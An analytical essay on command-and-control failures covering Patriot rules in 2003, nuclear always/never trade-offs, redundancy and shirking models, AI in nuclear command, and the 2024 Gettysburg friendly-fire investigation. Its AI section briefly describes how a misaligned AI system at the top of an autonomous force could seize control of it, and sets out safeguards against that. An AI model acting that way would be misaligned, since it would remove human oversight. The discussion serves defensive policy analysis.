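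Neither country can discover this sequence by testing only its own chain, because without B the test ends at step 1. A needs a separate team to play B, following A's intelligence service's best reconstruction of B's rules. It also needs controllers who show each team only what its sensors would detect. The controllers should record whether anyone fires and how long both sides take to return to normal after A finds the faulty sensor. The real B may be watching, so A should announce the exercise in advance.

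## Changing the chain without opening a new dangerous path

After an accident or a failed test, someone usually proposes a new rule, which can open new dangerous paths. In the spring of 2003, commanders changed the Patriot rules twice within a few weeks. The first change, the standby rule, gave "ready" a dangerous second meaning. The second required the Air Force to approve every engagement, which, by Hawley's account, took the batteries out of combat.

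### Always and never

The Air Force's restriction protected friendly aircraft almost perfectly, because batteries could not fire without approval. But suppose the rest of the war had brought nine more ballistic missiles and 41,000 more friendly sorties, and approval had always come too late to stop a missile. At the first month's rates, batteries under the old rules would have stopped almost every missile but shot down two more friendly aircraft. Under the restriction, they would have shot down no aircraft and let all nine missiles through. A single missile killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991, so the restriction could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. A headquarters can loosen them by approving some engagements in advance, for example against anything rising from a known launch area, but the battery then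 decides alone again in those cases.

Nuclear forces face the same conflict with far more at stake. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it the *always/never dilemma*. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that the weapons must always be available to the president, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might gain by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or be used without authority. Measures that serve one demand tend to weaken the other. If lower commanders may fire on their own authority, destroying the capital won't prevent retaliation, but an officer confused in battle may use a weapon wrongly. The political scientist Arceneaux argues that states that delegate this power early in a crisis endanger stability. Locks that open only with a code stop a thief, but they also stop a legitimate crew that never receives the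 code.

Sagan wrote in *The Limits of Safety* that US commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced by the blogger Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each sensor in a warning system misses 1 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless events, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

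| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks missed | Harmless events that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, either rule lowers one error rate but raises the other, whereas adding a third sensor lowers both. If the three sensors share a tenth of their failures, however, both error rates rise to about 0.12 per cent, four times as high as if they shared none.

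### Seven changes and their side effects

| Change | How it helps | What it costs | Path it can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time between steps | People can compare sources before acting | A slower response to a real attack | Rivals race to get ready in a crisis |
| Alerts that expire unless renewed | One false report can't keep forces on edge for days | Constant renewals | The alert lapses during a real attack |
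| A tested way to cancel | New evidence can still undo an order | Drills, and links that survive an attack | People give doubtful orders more freely |
| Separate teams for assessing and responding | The people under threat don't judge the evidence alone | Time for a handover | Each team assumes that the other has checked |
| Sources that fail differently | One fault seldom deceives both | Two kinds of equipment and training | Whatever chooses between them has no backup |
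| Limits on what one layer can set off | A mistake stays small | Less force against a large attack | An enemy uses up the limit with decoys |
| Fewer functions in software | Fewer hidden interactions | Slower or missing features | Crews improvise the missing function |

Feaver thought the best reforms were those that give a president more time, but the source of that time matters. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, estimated that incoming Russian missiles would hit about 20 minutes after the president was briefed. Sending and carrying out a launch order takes five to ten of those minutes, leaving perhaps ten for the decision. De-alerting, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, would make it impossible to launch before the Russian missiles hit.

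Sceptics reply that in a crisis each side would fear being the last to get ready, so both would start putting their forces back on alert. Whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. Inspections could make this race worse, because each side would learn at once that the other had started. The US government accepted the argument in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and kept nearly all its land-based missiles on alert. Ford proposed leaving the missiles ready but making it safer to wait, with missile defences and with command posts and communications that could survive a first strike. He expected little loss of deterrence. That seems right for communications, but a rival might see missile defences as a way to block its retaliation.

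Another way to gain time is to make the order reversible. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, proposed a version called "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. The president could order a response that would begin only after a few hours, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. If an attack killed the president, the response would go ahead. Winnefeld conceded that this opens one new path to a mistaken launch, in which a false warning leads to a launch order and then either the whole command system fails or the president is incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considered this combination extremely unlikely. It would be more likely if one cause produced several parts of it, such as an intruder who both faked the warning and cut the communications.

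An order that seems safe is also easier to give. Suppose a president would order an immediate launch on one in 1,000 false warnings, but a delayed launch on one in ten. The delayed option is then safer only if fewer than one in 100 cancellations fail. That failure rate has to be measured in tests with real crews and links. Leveson gives an example of how cancellation can fail in a missile defence system. A computer sends a launch station the command "fire enable", then identifies the target as friendly and sends "fire disable" over another channel. If the first message is delayed and arrives second, the station remains enabled. Numbering the messages would let the station ignore the older one, and a status report from the station would show the operators its actual state.

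If an officer must renew an expiring alert every hour and forgets one time in 50, the alert has a 38 per cent chance of lapsing at least once in a day. A reminder before each deadline would help, but if renewal takes a single click, crews may renew from habit and the alert will never expire. It is safer to require new evidence for each renewal and to have the system prompt a named person before it lowers the alert.

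In 2003, a Patriot battery detected fifteen false missiles. If it had been in automatic mode with its launchers ready, requiring a person's approval to fire more than two interceptors would have prevented most of the damage. The same limit could have let thirteen missiles through if all fifteen had been real. Limits work better on steps that can wait, such as sending up an airborne command post because a conference has convened.

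The design of nuclear weapons provides the strongest argument for using less software. Leveson credits three principles with preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that fire the weapon (isolation), the firing signal has a form that no accident is likely to imitate (incompatibility), and vital parts stop working in a fire before the barriers give way (inoperability). Simple mechanical devices can do much of this. NORAD's line tests in 1980 violated the principle of incompatibility because a routine message had the same form as a report of an attack. The need for a function remains after it is removed from the software, so if officers track missiles on a whiteboard instead, the analyst has to add the whiteboard to the map.

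### When an extra check adds risk

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added part can cause a failure that defeats all the other parts, as when a new guard works for the terrorists. People make less effort when they expect someone else to act, which Sagan called *social shirking*. And an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks, which he called *overcompensation*.

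His example of the first problem was an aircraft engine that can catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose that each engine stops without catching fire on one flight in 1,000 and catches fire on one in a million, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With one engine, it crashes about 1,001 times in a million flights. A second engine cuts this to three. A third leaves it at three, and a fourth raises it to four, because the fourth engine causes more crashes by catching fire than it prevents as a backup.

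In some real accidents, a single cause has disabled all the redundant parts. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. A backup of a different design might have survived, but the system would still have needed a part to decide which computer's output to use, and Downer points out that designers cannot keep adding backups for that part indefinitely.

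Social shirking depends heavily on how much less each person does. In Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's model, each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying it by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then:

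| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The three models' results agree on the benefit of a second guard, but with six guards they range from complete collapse to near-perfect protection. No public data showed which model was most accurate. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found that common failures could make security worse and that shirking increased the effect. Overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but it left the system more exposed to common failures. The simulation shows how Sagan's mechanisms could work but does not measure how strong they are in practice.

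Bunn also pointed out that extra people can make each person more effective. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force has enough people to require that nobody works alone on a critical task. He proposed measuring the effects of adding people in mock attacks designed by independent teams, since a guard force is unlikely to look hard for its own shirking.

The same calculation applies to officers reviewing a shot. Suppose a lone reviewer lets through 10 per cent of wrong shots. Two who work independently let through 1 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other and lets through 40 per cent, the pair lets through 16 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer alone. The pair does better than a lone reviewer only if each lets through less than about 32 per cent. A second reviewer is most likely to help if he has another source of information, records his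 judgment before seeing his colleague's, and can stop a shot but not start one. Even then, he will sometimes stop a shot at a real missile.

### Reviewing a rule change

An analyst can check any proposed change against the map of the whole chain. The two Patriot rules of 2003 show what each step might reveal.

1. Write down the wrong action that the change should prevent and the failure to act that it could cause, with a rough number for each. A rule that lists only the first has had half a review.
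2. Mark every command, display and default that the change affects, separately for each operating mode. For the standby rule, this would have exposed the second meaning of "ready".
3. Ask the neighbouring layers what they will now do differently, and look in the assumption register for entries that depend on the old rule.
4. Redo the time budget, including the case in which nobody answers. The Air Force's approval rule fails here for most ballistic missiles.
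5. Replay two events with real crews: the accident that prompted the change, and a real attack.
6. Set a date for looking at what people actually do, and have the rule lapse then unless somebody renews it.

The last step addresses what Feaver's testimony calls the "paradox of control". Tighter restrictions, which may prevent units from doing their jobs, give them more reason to find ways around the rules, and headquarters may not know about or understand these work-arounds. A battery that is forbidden to defend itself has an obvious motive to find a way around that rule.

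A commander who has just lost an aircraft may have only an hour for all these steps. An hour is enough for steps 1, 2 and 4 if the map already exists. The replays can follow while a temporary rule is in force.

### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, welcomed this non-binding agreement but thought it overshadowed a harder problem, AI's influence on the information leaders receive. Shanahan noted that a draft of the US declaration on military AI had called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered warning systems, which the 2024 agreement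 leaves out.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but "involved" is weaker than "in control". A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

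Suppose an AI model combines the sensor data and reports an attack with high confidence, leaving the president six minutes to decide. If he orders a launch, both agreements are satisfied because a human made the decision, even if the attack never happened. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, likewise warns that such tools can cause unintended escalation while a human remains formally in control.

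How far AI has already entered the nuclear chain is unclear. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI plans, although work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. In March, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, had called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast amounts of data, according to a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Both may be right, since a command can depend on AI for analysis without putting it in the systems that carry warnings and orders. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring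 ones "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, so drawing a boundary between the two groups would be a large job.

A *fail-safe review* could do part of this work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It calls for a new generation of them in every nuclear-armed state, because AI may invalidate the assumptions behind earlier reviews that systems behave as designed, that human judgment is central, and that testing can establish whether a technology works. The proposal is sound, but a review every few years will miss most changes to software that is updated every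 few months. Each new model in or near the warning chain should therefore trigger a smaller review. The reviewers will also need access to secrets that the organisations under review have reasons to withhold.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, looks further ahead, to forces in which autonomous systems have replaced most officers and soldiers. People in a chain of command can question an order, delay it or refuse it. If perfectly obedient machines replace them, one hacker, coup plotter or misaligned AI system at the top could control the whole force. Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, all borrowed from nuclear command:

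- *Integrity of command* makes sure that forces obey only genuine orders, through cryptographic checks and protected communications.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids weaknesses that all parts share.
- *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

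Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, but to resist checks on the soundness of their own orders. Each safeguard also weakens the "always" side. A failed cryptographic check blocks a genuine order, and a second party whose approval is needed may be dead or out of reach. Containment makes small failures more common. If ten separate systems each have a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10 per cent, although it is almost impossible that all ten are. But if all ten run the same flawed model, they may all be compromised together.

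None of this protects much against a false warning. An order based on one can be genuine and lawful, and a second official who reads the same AI summary will probably approve it. The second official therefore needs information from a source that the first official's AI model hasn't processed.

### Whether to keep AI out altogether

Leveson draws on the safety record to argue for excluding AI from nuclear command. She attributes the absence of a nuclear catastrophe to very conservative engineering, including keeping software out of critical functions. She argues that nobody can justify enough trust in AI for this use now or in the foreseeable future, and that in almost every case it isn't needed. She concedes that designers can no longer keep software out of critical functions, and wants them to use much stronger methods of analysis, but she does not extend this concession to AI.

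Others expect some uses of AI to make nuclear war less likely. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In their 2026 reassessment, they called China's agreement to human control a valuable first step but described overall progress among nuclear states as modest. Shanahan lists several possible benefits, including earlier and more consistent warning, better verification of arms control treaties, and safer warheads. But he thinks the dangers of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement in a launch probably outweigh these benefits. He therefore agrees with Leveson about using AI to launch weapons, and they differ mainly about using it for supporting work.

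The risk of using a model for that work depends on what its mistakes would set off and whether anyone could catch them in time. Engineers have months to check a model's work on a safer warhead design. A model that looks for intruders in a communications network can be useful if it alerts a technician, but if it is also allowed to disconnect suspicious computers, it could cut off a real warning during an attack. Having a model mark tracks for a second look adds work, but letting it remove tracks from the screen adds misses that nobody sees. Leveson's rule is the better default for judging whether an attack is under way, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test a model on and only minutes to correct it.

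Even an accurate model can be dangerous if a rival sees what it can do. Shanahan gives the example of AI that reliably finds submarines and mobile missile launchers. Its owner would have a much better view of a threat, but the rival could no longer count on its own submarines and launchers surviving a first strike. The rival would then have a reason to use them earlier in a crisis, or to let lower-level commanders fire them.

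## Investigating an accident and assigning responsibility

New rules usually follow accidents, so the quality of the investigation limits the quality of the rules. If investigators stop at the last person to act, the organisation will probably retrain or replace that person, and the next operator will get the same faulty inputs on the same screen. A better method is to reconstruct what information each layer had at the time, work out why its action made sense to the people who took it, and then test which changes would have prevented the accident.

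The main obstacle is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Anyone who reads about a friendly-fire accident already knows that the symbol on the screen was an aircraft, so the clues that pointed to an aircraft seem obvious and the clues that pointed to a missile are easy to forget.

The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 is a good practice case because the investigators condemned one man's decision but also described failures at almost every level around him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises their findings in a paragraph. The Navy released the 152-page report on 4 December 2025 after removing names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*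 quote from it at length.

### The night of 21 December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the strike group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships.

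Between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC, *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected before the missile struck, and both men survived. The second crew lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

### What each layer knew

| Who | What they took to be true | What was happening | Who could have corrected them |
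|---|---|---|---|
| *Gettysburg*'s watch team | IFF and the Link 16 data link were working | IFF was down, and the link had been unreliable for weeks | Crew members who had seen the faults |
| The same team | All friendly aircraft had landed | At least three F/A-18s were still in the air | The carrier |
| *Gettysburg*'s captain | Cruise missiles were approaching | F/A-18s were coming in to land | His watch team or the carrier |
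| Strike group staff | *Gettysburg* was firing at missiles | It was firing at the group's own aircraft | The pilots, and a military lawyer who saw friendly symbols on a display |

The last column is partly inference. If the beliefs in the second column had been true, firing would have been reasonable. The display labelled the jets "unknown". An unknown object is very likely to be a missile if it does not answer a working IFF system, no friendly aircraft are flying, and the enemy has been firing cruise missiles.

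Several conditions made these beliefs harder to correct. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that the watch was changing over as the aircraft returned. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots, so the team may have had little history on the tracks. The group's airborne radar aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, had radar trouble. Link 16, which lets friendly aircraft report their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

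An investigator should then ask how each false belief arose, which usually means tracing it to decisions made days or weeks earlier. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training at sea for the group but cut this to two because it was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators that the staff never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. In the 45 days before the shootdown, *Gettysburg* spent only seven with the group. It arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes. Its watch team did not understand how or when the aircraft would return.

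Accounts of the findings differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Navy's summary lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake), but doesn't mention equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. According to TWZ, however, a senior officer said that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships well beyond *Gettysburg*, and the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system since the shootdown. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the remedy was training, and might leave the same fault on other ships.

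### Which changes would have broken the path

The effects in this table are judgments, not findings of the investigation.

| Change | Likely effect | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF | Very probably prevents both shots | The ship's technicians, and the offices responsible for its software |
| Telling the watch team that IFF is down | Probably prevents them, because silence no longer suggests a missile | Whoever on the ship knew of the fault |
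| Asking the carrier which aircraft are still up | Almost certainly prevents them, if the answer comes in time | The captain or his watch team |
| Full radar coverage throughout | Uncertain, since coverage returned before the shots | The captain, by delaying the helicopter |
| Ten days of joint training | Uncertain, but makes the crew likelier to ask the carrier | Commanders above the ship |
| An immediate cease-fire | Too late for the first aircraft, perhaps in time for the second | Strike group staff |

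The investigation also needs to consider how each change would affect the response to a real missile. Telling the watch team about the IFF fault would have taken almost no time, but a crew under attack may not have time to ask the carrier.

The delay in ordering a cease-fire did no further damage, though it could have if the crew had gone on to fire at the third aircraft. According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report at 23:25. During that time a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But *Gettysburg* had fired both missiles by the end of 23:26, so most of the delay came after the last launch.

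The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The times are given only to the minute, so he could have had anywhere from a few seconds to nearly two minutes to intervene. A few seconds would hardly have been enough to understand the first report, so no one can judge whether the criticism is fair without knowing how many seconds he had.

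### Was the captain's decision wrong at the time?

The investigators faulted the captain even though his equipment and his team had let him down. They concluded that, given "the totality of information available" to him, his decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

Hindsight can easily distort a judgment like this one. Information can be on a ship without reaching its captain, and the same investigation found that this captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Blaming him for what he did not know is fair only if he could have found out and had a reason to try.

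He had reason to be less sure that every aircraft had landed, because he knew that the original plan no longer held. When commanders reassigned the strike aircraft, he was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. His ship's IFF had also failed repeatedly, and the investigators concluded that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency.

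The track itself was another reason to doubt that every aircraft had landed. Suppose the watch team was 95 per cent sure that they all had. Suppose also that there was a 5 per cent chance of a missile appearing on that course in those few minutes, and a 90 per cent chance of an aircraft appearing there if any were still returning. The chance of a friendly track was then 4.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.9), so a track that did appear was almost as likely to be an aircraft (47 per cent) as a missile (53 per cent). To bring the chance of an aircraft below 2 per cent, the team would have had to be about 99.9 per cent sure that nobody was still flying.

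On these invented figures, a 53 per cent chance of a missile would have justified firing if there had been no time to ask anyone, because a cruiser has hundreds of people aboard. But the figures also show how useful it would have been to ask the carrier. The investigators' case against the captain therefore depends on whether he had time to ask, and they found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

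Investigators can test a verdict that blames the captain by replaying the displays and radio calls up to the moment of firing to other crews. They mix in recordings of real attacks and don't reveal how any of the incidents ended. If eight crews in ten fire, the captain did what most people in his position would have done, and replacing him will change little. If only one in ten fires, his decision was unusual.

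A simpler check is to compare the captain's decisions to fire the two missiles. The second missile missed, but the decision to fire it was no better than the decision to fire the first, so anyone who judges the first much more harshly is judging the captain on luck.

### Cause, blame and the duty to maintain the system

A *cause* here is a condition without which the accident would not have happened. The IFF fault was very probably one. The helicopter landing may have been another, but nobody did anything wrong by landing it. *Blame* also requires that a person fell short of what others could fairly expect given the information, time, training and authority they had. The *duty to maintain the system* comes with a post and exists whether or not an accident ever happens. Someone has to keep the IFF working, someone has to tell the watch when it fails, and someone has to notice when too many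 safeguards are weak at once.

When an accident needs several errors, the fact that each would have been harmless alone does not excuse the people who made them. Suppose two technicians must each test a transponder before a flight, both skip the test, and the aircraft is lost. Each can say that the other's test would have found the fault. If that were a good defence, adding a second test would remove all responsibility for skipping the first.

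A better defence is that skipping one check among many adds little risk, so it deserves little blame. This holds if the other checks work, or if the person has good reason to think they do. It fails for anyone who knows, or whose job is to know, that the other checks are failing too. Senior commanders are often in that position because only they receive reports about equipment, training and planning from several ships.

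Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions and back one another up, though nobody can be sure that it would have saved the aircraft. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for his missed assessment than for a bad shot, because he was not judging a track on a screen while a missile might be on its way.

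His admission does not reduce the captain's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among people. The captain should have checked before firing, and the fleet commander should have recognised how weak the group's defences against such a mistake had become. The investigators wrote that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown.

However, the captain's error is much easier to find because it happened at a known minute, while a failure to add up risks can't be traced to a single moment. The Navy did look beyond the ship from the start, opening three inquiries, including one into the forces deployed with the strike group (Breaking Defense, 2025). But Wikoff's failure is described in his own comments on the report, in words he chose. When a force investigates itself, the people who approve the findings may also hold the duties in question,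 so there is good reason for outsiders to examine the higher levels of command.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling who was held responsible for what. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes a senior Navy official saying the service took action "across all the operators involved", ranging from withdrawing watch qualifications to procedures under military law. The official felt no obligation to publish the results. Some reports say the Navy "relieved" the captain in January 2025, a term the Navy uses for routine handovers as well as dismissals. According to the Navy, he left on schedule and under regular circumstances (Military.com, 2025).

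Discretion can be justified because people who expect public punishment may hide the faults that investigators need to hear about. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Details from the pilot's account of the shootdown reached social media without authorisation, and the investigators said the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or answering for it. The Navy could protect individuals and still publish what action it took at each position, from the watch team to the fleet commander. Outsiders could then see whether anyone above the captain faced consequences.

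### Three verdicts compared

The verdicts on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 differed from the one on *Gettysburg*. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. This seems fair, because the crew had about a minute, a hostile symbol, no IFF reply and hardly anyone to ask. But the finding doesn't cover the people who should have delivered the battery's radios and identification codes, or those who chose such broad criteria for classifying a missile. An investigation that stops at the crew is incomplete, whether it finds "no negligence" or "human error".

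The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case is the hardest of the three verdicts to defend, because the board faulted him for not aborting a launch he had never intended. A stronger criticism is that he gave his order without confirming which mode the batteries were in. But the commanders who wrote the standby rule had created that danger, and they had days to think about it, while he had seconds.

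The criticism of the battle watch captain in the *Gettysburg* case resembles that reprimand, since both men failed to stop an engagement already under way. But the Patriot director had no message as clear as "Stop shooting at us". The *Gettysburg*'s captain had more ways to avoid the mistake than the Tornado crew, because he could ask the carrier, he knew that the plan had changed, and he had authority over the ship whose equipment kept failing. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators found some culpability throughout the chain of command but placed most of it on him. That is fair for the decision to fire, but it would be less fair for the weeks before, when other people controlled the training schedule and much of the equipment problem lay in software used across the fleet.

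### The losses of 2026

Official findings on the latest losses do not yet support comparisons of this kind. On 2 March, CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

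Central Command has given only a preliminary assessment of the F-16 loss near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, attributing it to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that the Pentagon will now use this term instead of "friendly fire" whenever friendly units engage US or allied forces. Unlike the old term, it suggests that the cause lies with whoever chose the target. By that definition, the *Gettysburg* shootdown was also "incorrect targeting", although the failed IFF, the shortened training and the belief that everyone had landed came before anyone chose a target.
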